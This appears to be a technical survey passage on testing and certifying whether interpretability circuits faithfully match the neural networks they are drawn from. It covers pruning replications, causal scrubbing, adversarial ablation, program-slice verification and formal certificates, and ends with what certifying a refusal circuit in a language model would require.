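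A replication of OpenAI's research on sparse circuits shows how large the difference can be. OpenAI trained sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, then pruned them by training a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while the model still performed a narrow task. A node is a single number at one place in a layer, such as one entry in a head's query. The replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models at the same level of performance, and that the circuits look interpretable. But the pruning rewarded circuits for doing the task, not for matching the original network.

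One task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". The researcher replaced it with a nonsense task, in which the right word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model trained on stories has no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needed fewer nodes, about 10, but 30 is still very few. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the network performs the task at all.

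Even on the real pronoun task, the circuit worked differently from the network. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit kept that head but none of the nodes for its queries and keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still found the name because the remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Anyone reading this circuit would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need to direct its attention.

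Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. In a circuit for choosing between "him" and "her", one node was negative on female names, whereas in the original model it was positive on male names. Another node recorded the gender of the first name in the sentence and used it to choose the pronoun, though in the original model its value at the last token didn't depend on that name. A third node recognised questions only after pruning.

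The most worrying result for safety is that pruning can produce a circuit that does well on the training prompts but fails on new ones. In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first name. The training prompts always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The opposite-gender rule always fails when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 89 percent of mixed pairs and 81 percent of same-gender pairs, so it could not have been relying on that rule. The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the training prompts. Many of those 77 circuits almost never gave the right answer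 on same-gender pairs.

In these cases the two rules gave the same outputs on the training prompts, and pruning often kept the rule that the network did not use. Similarly, if every harmful request in the training set mentioned a weapon, pruning might find a circuit that detects weapons, even if the network refuses for broader reasons.

The researcher studied small models on simple tasks and used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, the researcher thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results are evidence against this pruning method, but they don't settle whether training sparse models is a good idea.

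### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Layer normalisation can make a weak circuit look strong. Ablating most of the network usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation before the logits scales up the output of the remaining components.

Suppose the running vector has two numbers and is divided by its length, after which the first number determines how strongly the model favours the right answer. In the full network the vector is (2, 10), which has a length of about 10.2, so the first number becomes 0.20. A circuit keeps only a tenth of the first number and very little of the second, giving (0.2, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.28, so the first number becomes 0.71. The circuit therefore favours the right answer more than three times as strongly as the full network does, despite having a tenth of the evidence for it.

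The researcher who ran the replication confirmed that the running vector was smaller in the pruned models, then tried freezing the normalisation. Freezing means recording the amount by which the full network divides its vector on each prompt, then dividing the circuit's vector by the same amount. In the example, the circuit's first number would become 0.2/10.2, or 0.02, a tenth of the full network's value. As expected, circuits with frozen normalisation had to be much larger to perform as well as those without it.

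Freezing did not reliably produce better circuits, however. In the larger of two models, circuits found with freezing did better on the same-gender sentences than circuits found by ordinary pruning. In the smaller model, they unexpectedly did worse. The researcher tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs, so this difference may come partly from lucky or unlucky settings.

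Freezing also hides the circuit's dependence on the full network, as fixing the attention weights does in attribution graphs. The recorded amount comes from the full network, so someone who has only the circuit can't work it out for a new prompt.

### Swapping values in the full network

Some tests avoid most of this distortion by leaving the full network in place. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input and replace one internal value with the value it takes on another input. They then check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

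Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think one component stores the sum of the first two. That component should hold 3 on the input (1, 2, 3) and 9 on (4, 5, 6). If they run the network on the first input but replace the component's value with the 9 from the second, the network should answer 9 + 3, or 12. If it still answers 6, the component does not play that role in the network, even if it does in a circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind such tests, in which an explanation is a simpler algorithm that must be faithful to the network's details.

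An interchange intervention on the original model would show that the node that appeared to record the gender of the first name did not do so in that model. The node's value at the last token didn't depend on the first name, so swapping that value between two sentences that differed only in the first name would have no effect.

Interchange interventions require researchers to know what to look for. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses about which parts of a network match which parts of an algorithm can miss the network's actual structure. An interchange intervention on one component also reveals little about the components that an explanation leaves out.

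Causal scrubbing tests the whole explanation at once. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the method with a network that has four components of interest. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, D checks whether either test succeeded, and C is irrelevant.

If the hypothesis is right, A's outputs on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. B's outputs on these inputs should not be interchangeable, because the second number is greater than 3 only in (5, 6, 7). C's output can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the network's output and makes every replacement the hypothesis allows, choosing at random among suitable inputs. The researchers then measure how much of the network's performance remains.

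Redwood Research applied this demanding test to induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A simple account of how these heads work in a two-layer model recovered only 35 percent of the performance. Adding several more pathways to the account raised this to 86 percent. In a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, the researchers' most detailed explanation recovered 72 percent.

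Causal scrubbing should also reveal the flaw in the circuit with uniform attention. That circuit leaves out the queries and keys, which implies that they don't matter, so the test would replace them with queries and keys from random prompts. In the original model, the head would then often attend to the wrong token, and performance should fall.

Passing the test is not enough to justify substituting the circuit for the network. A hypothesis in which every component matters passes trivially. The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, such as harmful requests and mentions of weapons. An explanation that omits components that work against the behaviour can also seem more complete than it is. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this would change the result most, which should reveal such omissions.

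One of the people who devised causal scrubbing wrote a few months later that they were confused about how to interpret its scores. Another thought that few researchers had adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and that those explanations were in fact bad.

### Ablating only some of the rest

A standard faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so it can miss components that cancel each other out. Suppose one omitted component adds 3 to the refusal score and another subtracts 3. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit passes the test. On another prompt, only the second component might be active, and the network could comply while the circuit refuses. Ablating the two components separately would have shown that both matter.

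*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore sets a stricter standard. If some components are truly unimportant on a prompt, ablating any combination of them, fully or partly, should not change the output. This resembles Ranganath and colleagues' result that a correct program slice behaves the same whatever the outcomes of the removed tests.

The stricter standard also solves the problem of merging circuits. Suppose S₁ meets it on one prompt and S₂ on another. Any set that contains S₁ must also work on the first prompt, and any set that contains S₂ must work on the second, so the merged circuit, which contains both, works on both prompts. In the earlier example, ablating component s while keeping v would have changed the refusal score on fiction prompts, so the stricter test would have revealed the problem before anyone merged the circuits.

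Nobody can test every combination. Just 100 omitted components have about 10³⁰ subsets, even without partial ablation. The 2025 method tests random combinations instead. It divides the network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original, and trains a function to predict how important each piece is on a given input, from 0 to 1. If the importance is g, the method multiplies the piece by

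> m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece (g = 1) always stays at full strength, while an unimportant one (g = 0) can have any strength from zero to full.

Random tests easily find two components that cancel each other out, but can miss larger combinations. If the output changes only when 20 particular components are all absent, a test that removes each component with a probability of one half will find this about once in a million attempts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches only the components their method classes as unimportant for the most damaging combination to ablate.

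In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, randomly ablating supposedly unimportant components raised the prediction loss only modestly, from 2.71 to 2.84. An adversarial search for damaging combinations of these components had a much larger effect. The KL divergence from the original model reached 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Ablating some combinations can therefore change the model's output drastically, although random ablation gave little sign of this.

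### How strong the adversary should be

An unrestricted adversary can break even a good circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose 10,000 unused components each add or subtract 0.001 on a particular prompt, more or less at random, so they nearly cancel out. Ablating a random half of them typically changes the total by about 0.05. An adversary could instead ablate only those that subtract, leaving about 5,000 that each add 0.001. This shifts the output by about 5, even though none of these components does anything meaningful.

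Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of text. In the example, the components that each add 0.001 on one prompt would have a random mix of positive and negative effects on the next, typically totalling only about 0.07. A mechanism the circuit wrongly omitted would push in the same direction on many prompts, so the adversary could still exploit it. The divergence of 40 occurred under this restriction, on a batch of 128 passages, so noise specific to one prompt is unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers suspect that much more robust decompositions are possible.

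For rare harms, however, the restriction may remove the most important evidence. A component that makes the model comply with one prompt in 10,000 has no consistent effect across a batch, so its effect is hard to distinguish from noise. Dropping the restriction would help the adversary find such components but would also produce many false alarms, and the adversary would still not search for new prompts.

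Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations people will realistically perform, and on which inputs. They also suggest tolerating failures on a few inputs if the results on the rest are as expected. This approach is sensible for explaining or editing a model, but not for establishing a safety property.

### When every circuit can be listed

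These tests matter more because more than one small circuit can match a given network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit non-unique when a different circuit also matches the network within a chosen tolerance, and calls the non-uniqueness strong when the two have little in common. A search usually returns one circuit and doesn't show how many others would have done equally well.

Some experiments used networks so small that researchers could list every possible circuit. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of a few neurons each. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Several of its circuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, and many of these circuits were not contained in one another.

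The researchers first tried to separate the circuits by comparing their outputs on inputs with added random noise and on larger numbers such as (0, 10), which should give the same answer as (0, 1). The two best candidates, circuits 34 and 44, performed too similarly to choose between them. When the researchers retrained the network without noise, the tests conflicted, with one circuit doing better on noisy inputs and another on large ones.

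They then changed the values of individual neurons. For a neuron inside the circuit, they made the same change in the circuit and the full network and compared the effects. For a neuron outside it, they changed only the full network, whose output should have stayed about the same if the circuit was a complete explanation.

| | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron inside the circuit | Circuit 34 matched slightly better | Most circuits matched |
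| Neuron outside the circuit | Little effect for either circuit | Both circuits failed |

Interventions therefore favoured circuit 34, which observation alone had not done. But the difference was small, and the researchers were not convinced that they had found the right circuit. Extreme values inside the circuit were uninformative, probably because these neurons' responses level off at large values, so different circuits give the same response.

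The failures outside the circuit are harder to interpret because the excluded neurons can affect the output, but only at values that may never occur in normal use. This matters only if those neurons can take such values on the inputs of interest, so anyone proving that a circuit matches its network has to specify which replacement values the proof covers.

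## Certificates that a circuit agrees with its network

A certificate is a proof that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the network's output for every input in a stated set. A faithfulness score covers only a sample of that set. Software engineers developed a similar proof for program slices smaller than dependence tracing can justify. They first propose a slice, then prove that it agrees with the original program.

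### Checking a slice against its program

The program below, from *Using Relational Verification for Program Slicing* (Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, 2019), has two inputs, N and h. The slicing criterion is the value of `x` at line 9.

```
      full program                    slice for x

 1    i = 0                           i = 0
 2    x = 0                           x = 0
 3    while i < N:                    while i < N:
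 4        if i < N - 1:                   if i < N - 1:
 5            x = h                           (do nothing)
 6        else:                           else:
 7            x = 42                          x = 42
 8        i = i + 1                       i = i + 1
 9    print x                         print x
```

The slice can omit line 5 because the last pass through the loop always overwrites `x` with 42. If N is 3 and h is 7, `x` is 0, 7, 7 and 42 at successive loop tests in the full program and 0, 0, 0 and 42 in the slice. A slicer that only traces dependences would keep line 5, because dependences alone don't show that line 7 always sets the final value of `x`.

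Beckert and colleagues replace line 5 with an instruction that does nothing, then pass the original and edited programs to a relational verifier, which proves facts about two programs together. The slice is valid if both programs reach the criterion equally often, with the same values each time. Unlike Weiser's definition, this definition also covers inputs on which the original program never finishes.

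The proof follows the two programs in lockstep and needs a relation between their variables that holds at every loop test. *SemSlice*, by Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, gives the relation that their tool found for this example without human help. It says that both programs have the same number of passes left and that, if none are left, `x` has the same value in both. The relation holds at the start because `x` is 0 in both programs. It continues to hold because a pass that isn't the last leaves at least one to go, and the last pass sets `x` to 42 in both. The two programs therefore end with the same value of `x` for every N and h.

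The tool has several ways to choose which lines to delete. This example becomes 19 instructions in the low-level language the tool works on. Trying every possible slice left 15 instructions and took 4,065 checks and 118 seconds. Deleting one instruction at a time left 16 and took seven checks and under a second. The quicker method misses deletions that work only in groups. For example, if a program adds 50 to `x` and then subtracts 50, removing both lines keeps the result the same, but removing only one changes it.

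A third method starts with an empty program as its candidate. Whenever the verifier finds an input on which the candidate is wrong, the tool adds the dynamic slice for that input. Beckert and colleagues argue that this always makes progress, because merged dynamic slices stay valid for all the inputs they came from. The `total` program from De Lucia and colleagues is a counterexample to that claim, so the search could get stuck. It still couldn't return a wrong slice, because it returns only a candidate the verifier has approved or, if time runs out, the original program.

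The verifier can also fail to approve a valid slice. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so some checks run out of time. The lockstep requirement prevents the tool from deleting a whole loop, even one that does nothing. These failures only make slices larger than necessary.

Beckert and colleagues say that the effort of proving two programs equivalent depends mainly on how much they differ, and much less on their size. This helps with slices that differ from the original program by a few lines, but it would probably help much less with a circuit that omits 99 percent of its network.

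### One query for the circuit and the network

Hadad and colleagues apply the same idea to circuits. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed the same input to both, and use a neural network verifier to search for an input on which the outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the circuit has a certificate.

Let N(z) be the network's output on input z, and C(z | u) the circuit's output when the ablated components have the values u. A circuit is input-robust over a set of inputs Z if

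> |C(z | u) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is the tolerance and u is fixed, for example at zero.

The two-neuron network with a trigger has a refusal score of a − 2 × ReLU(a + t − 1), and its circuit has a score of a. Suppose Z is the region where a is between 0 and 1 and t is between 0 and 0.05. The scores differ by 2 × ReLU(a + t − 1), which is at most 0.1 in Z, so the circuit is input-robust there with a tolerance of 0.1. The trigger, t = 1, is outside Z, so this guarantee doesn't cover it, and the difference there can be as large as 2.

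The second kind of certificate, patching robustness, fixes the circuit's input and varies the replacement values:

> |C(x | u) − N(x)| ≤ δ for every u in U(Z)

Here x is a chosen input, and U(Z) contains every set of values that the ablated components take when the full network runs on an input z in Z. To check this, the verifier runs the network on z and copies the ablated components' values into the circuit, which runs on x.

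Patching robustness is a weak requirement when Z is small. If Z contains only x, the ablated components receive their normal values, so every circuit passes, including one with no components. A circuit that passes with a slightly larger Z may still depend on the full network for most of its information.

Input robustness is closer to what is needed for the circuit to stand in for the network, and it provides the first condition of the margin rule for proving that a harm score stays below a limit.

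However, the joint query contains the full network, so a verifier that can handle the query can probably also check the safety property on the network directly. This makes it less likely that a circuit would allow proofs about networks too large to verify directly. The certificate could still save work if comparing two similar networks is easier than analysing one of them, as it often is for programs. It could also be worth computing if researchers want to draw many conclusions from the same circuit, since they would need to certify it only once.

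### When a larger circuit does worse

Adding statements back to a slice that preserves a program's dependences never makes it wrong, but adding components to a circuit can. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network takes a number x from 0 to 1 and has three components:

```
 c1 = ReLU(x)
 c2 = ReLU(x)
 c3 = x
 output = c1 - c2 + c3
```

In a network that sums three components, c1 = x, c2 = −x and c3 = x, the first two cancel, so the output is x. With zero ablation, the circuit {c3} matches the network exactly, but adding c1 makes the output 2x. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at the full network, because removing any single component changes the output.

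*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes similar oddities in the tests that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit. Some circuits that fail the completeness test pass it after losing components, and some that count as minimal contain smaller circuits that pass all the same tests.

A test is monotonic if every circuit that contains a passing circuit also passes. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds for a test that combines their two kinds of robustness:

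> |C(z | u) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z and every u in U(Z′)

The proof requires Z′ to contain all of Z. It also requires that, for any two inputs in Z′ and any choice of components, a single input in Z′ gives the chosen components their values from the first input and the remaining components their values from the second.

Adding a component to the circuit replaces its substitute value with its true value on z. Because z is also in Z′, that true value was already one of the possible substitutes. Because values can be combined freely, the test already covered it in combination with all the others. The larger circuit therefore can't produce an error that the test hasn't already ruled out.

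Free mixing is a demanding condition. The three-component network fails it because c1 and c2 are always equal, so no input makes one 0.2 and the other 0.9. The circuit {c3} passes the combined test because the substitutes for c1 and c2 always cancel, but adding c1 to the circuit breaks the cancellation. Components of real networks often depend on the same inputs, so many real networks will probably fail the condition too.

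Letting the replacement values vary independently, including in combinations that never occur, would make the test monotonic, but in this example only the full network would then pass. A monotonic test may require a much larger circuit, as the adversarial ablations of Bushnaq and colleagues did.

### Four degrees of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" using a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. Its six components are:

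```
 v1 = x2
 v2 = x1                  v3 = x1
 v4 = x1 XOR x2           v5 = x1 XOR x2
 v6 = 0
```

The network combines all six with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do the two copies of x₁ XOR x₂, so the output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

| Degree | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
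|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | {v1, v6} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

The circuit {v1, v6} still works without v6, but not without v1. In {v1, v2, v3}, removing either v2 or v3 alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not, as with the two lines that add and subtract 50. The circuit {v2, v4} works because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Neither of its components is enough by itself, but the circuit is still twice the size of {v1}.

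Circuits that meet stronger forms of minimality generally take more work to find. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with about log n tests. Finding a locally minimal one can take a number of tests proportional to n². If the test is monotonic, trying to remove each component once produces a subset-minimal circuit.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network makes it fail the test. If the test is monotonic, every passing circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, and the smallest collection of components that does so is a smallest passing circuit. Listing every blocking set is usually impractical, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit. The experiments used blocking sets of up to three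 components, and the simpler search sometimes found circuits that matched this bound, which means those circuits were as small as possible.

Knowing that a circuit is minimal isn't enough to identify the network's mechanism. For example, the circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} share no components, yet both match the network on every input.

### What the experiments certified

Hadad and colleagues tested four small vision networks. One classifies photographs, one traffic signs, and one handwritten digits. The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts control values for a taxiing aircraft from images of a runway. The components were neurons in the digit network and filters in the other three. Each filter detects a small pattern throughout an image.

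For each network, the team made at least 100 batches of three images and looked for a separate circuit for each batch. Both search methods started with the full network and tried removing each component in turn by zero ablation. The sampling method kept a removal if the circuit stayed within the tolerance on the three images. The certified method kept it only if the verifier proved that the circuit stayed within the tolerance on those images and every image close to one of them.

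| Network | Sampled circuits later proved robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (72 filters) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (48 filters) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (8 filters) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampling method took less than a second per circuit. All the certified circuits were robust, but the method that produced them guarantees this, since it rejects any removal that the verifier can't certify. Most sampled circuits failed, and the certified ones were only slightly larger, which is more informative.

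The sampling method was a weak baseline, however, because it checked only the three images and kept removing components as long as the difference stayed within the tolerance. A circuit found this way may be so close to the limit that a tiny change to an image pushes the difference past it. Checking thousands of slightly altered images during the search might have produced more robust circuits, though it would not have proved that they were robust.

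The certificates cover a very small range of inputs. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.01 on the digit network and 0.001 on the traffic signs, which is almost invisible. Each certificate is in effect a proof of a conditioned slice, with the condition that the input is nearly identical to one of three images. The team also used only images that the classifiers labelled correctly, or on which TaxiNet's error was small, so the certificates apply only near inputs that the networks handled well.

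Certified circuits grew when the team widened the neighbourhoods. Allowing pixels to change by 0.05 increased the average digit circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, which was most of the network. For TaxiNet, increasing the limit from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the eight filters in the circuit.

The tolerances were also generous. The circuit's logit for the correct class could differ from the network's by up to 2 for photographs and digits, and by up to 5 for traffic signs. If the other logits stay the same, raising one by 2 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 7, and raising it by 5 multiplies them by about 150. An increase of 5 in a harmful token's logit would raise its probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 percent.

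This criterion also ignored the logits of the other classes, so a certified circuit could choose a different answer from the network. The team tried a stricter criterion on the digit network, which required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and passed 73 percent of the time, while certified circuits needed an average of 12.0 neurons.

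In the tests of patching robustness, circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed between 33 and 63 percent of the time. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31 percent of the photograph cases. The replacement values came from near-copies of the original image, so the tests are much milder than resample ablation with an unrelated input. Circuits certified this way were smaller when the near-copies were closer to the original. The average digit circuit had 11.3 neurons when pixels could change by 0.005 and 23.2 when they could change by 0.05.

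### Keeping track of what was removed

Another approach is to build a smaller network that is guaranteed to err only in a known direction. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes how to shrink a network so that if the smaller version has the desired property, the original must have it too.

Suppose a harm score is ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x). Replacing it with 2 × ReLU(x) removes a neuron and never lowers the score. If the new score stays below a limit for every x in some range, so does the original. But the new score can exceed a limit when the original doesn't. For x from 0 to 1, the new score reaches 2 and the original only 1.8, so a limit of 1.9 would produce a false alarm. When this happens, Elboher and colleagues make the smaller network more accurate and check again. Their method significantly improved the performance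 of Marabou, an existing verifier.

This provides the inclusion needed for proving safety, whereas zero or mean ablation discards any harm that the omitted components might have added.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example closer to a circuit. The proof deletes three neurons but adds the full range of their possible contributions to the next layer. The smaller network produces a range of outputs for each input, and that range always contains the original network's output.

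For the two-neuron network with a trigger, h2 can be anything from 0 to 1 when t is unrestricted. Replacing h2 with this range gives a refusal score between a − 2 and a, which is correct but too wide to prove that the network refuses anything. If t must be 0, h2 can only be 0, so the refusal score is exactly a and we can prove that the network refuses harmful requests. It is hard to find ranges narrow enough to be useful.

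Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* when they tried to turn explanations of small transformers into proofs. Their method, pessimal ablation, gives the unexplained parts of a model whichever values would reduce its performance most, so the result is a true lower bound on accuracy.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. Proving a model's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses part of this explanation of how the models work needs only about 2²⁵, roughly four million times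 fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent. Another proof needs about 2²¹ operations and guarantees at least 70.2 percent.

These proofs cover every input the model can receive, unlike the certificates for vision networks. But a lower bound on average accuracy is too loose to rule out rare harms. The 95.3 percent guarantee allows nearly 60 times as many errors as the models actually made, and it doesn't show which inputs might cause them.

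Gross and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to small, apparently random values in the models' weights. When they set one group of weights to zero, the group that carries information about the order of the numbers, accuracy barely changed. But such values might not stay harmless in combination, so a proof has to cover the worst way they could add up. In a larger model with more components, this worst case could grow until the proof guarantees almost nothing.

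### Certificates that prove something else

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies that slightly altering the set of examples used to find a circuit would not change which components are chosen for it. The word "certified" therefore doesn't always refer to agreement with the network.

The method runs a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with 60 percent probability. It keeps a component only if there is strong statistical evidence that the search would select it in more than 95 percent of such subsets. Changing one example can affect only the 40 percent of subsets that contain it, so the search would still select the component in more than 55 percent of subsets, a majority. With two changes, a majority is no longer guaranteed, so the certificate covers at most one change.

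A stable circuit can still behave very differently from its network. For each of 100 kinds of object, Anani and colleagues found a circuit in an image classifier and tested it only on pictures of that object. On a set of natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers, their best circuits were right 94 percent of the time, while the full network was right 9 percent of the time. A circuit that always named its own object would have scored 100 percent on this test. The method may be a good way to make a classifier more accurate on a known class, but the circuits don't reproduce the network's mistakes.

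Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, come closer to the standard that Reps and Yang proved for slices, because they compare internal steps as well as outputs. They divide the network and its explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's internal numbers into the explanation's symbols, and another translates them back. The explanation must then satisfy four axioms:

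| | Using the explanation for all steps up to i | Using it for step i only |
|---|---|---|
| The internal state after step i matches | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 |
| The network's final output stays the same | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |

Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a stated distribution. Passing the tests for single steps doesn't guarantee passing the others, because small errors can build up across steps.

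Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the formula's clauses, and the second tries different combinations of true and false. They compared two accounts of what the second layer's neurons compute. With 95 percent confidence, the more detailed account was wrong about the internal state on at most 18.2 percent of formulas, and the simpler one on at most 30.9 percent. But inserting the detailed account into the network changed the final answer on up to 1.3 percent of formulas, compared with 0.3 percent for the simpler one.

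A test based only on outputs would therefore have favoured the account that described the network's internal state less accurately. The axioms reveal the difference, but Palumbo and colleagues check them by sampling, so the results are statistical estimates rather than proofs for every input. They found no mismatches in the first layer's internal state, which puts the error rate below about 1 in 27,000 for formulas of the same kind.

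### What a certificate for refusal would have to cover

These methods are hard to scale in principle as well as in practice. Checking a property of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard it is to find circuits. Hadad and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that explanations with formal guarantees are often computationally intractable. Quasi-minimality and the fast binary search for it also come from Adolfi and colleagues, but quasi-minimality is the weakest of the four guarantees about size.

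Worst-case results don't rule out success on particular networks. The best verifiers now handle some models with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges. Anani and colleagues leave language models to future work.

To certify a refusal circuit in a language model, researchers would first need a set of prompts. The neighbourhoods used for images don't carry over well to text, because a token can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers could let the vectors that represent the tokens vary a little, but most points in the resulting region would correspond to no text, and the region might not include any change of wording.

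Counting changed tokens is more natural, but the number of variants grows quickly with each change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ in one token and about 475 billion that differ in two. The model could be run on every one-token variant, so those would not need a proof. For the two-token variants, a proof would have to handle many prompts at once. Even then it would cover only close variants of one request, while a jailbreak can rewrite the request completely.

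The certificate would also have to cover every partial reply that might arise and any values from other prompts that might replace the ablated components. Fixing the replacement values, for instance at their averages, removes the second requirement, but the proof then applies only to the circuit with those values.

Researchers would also have to decide what to compare between the circuit and the network. If the property depends on a judge's label for the whole reply, the verifier would need to analyse the judge together with the model. Comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens avoids having to analyse the judge.

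That choice requires a very small tolerance. For a 200-token reply, the worst-case limit was about 1 in 2 million on each next-token prediction. A certificate that instead limits the difference in every logit would need a limit of about one millionth. The vision experiments allowed differences of 2 to 5 in a single logit, on images almost identical to the originals.
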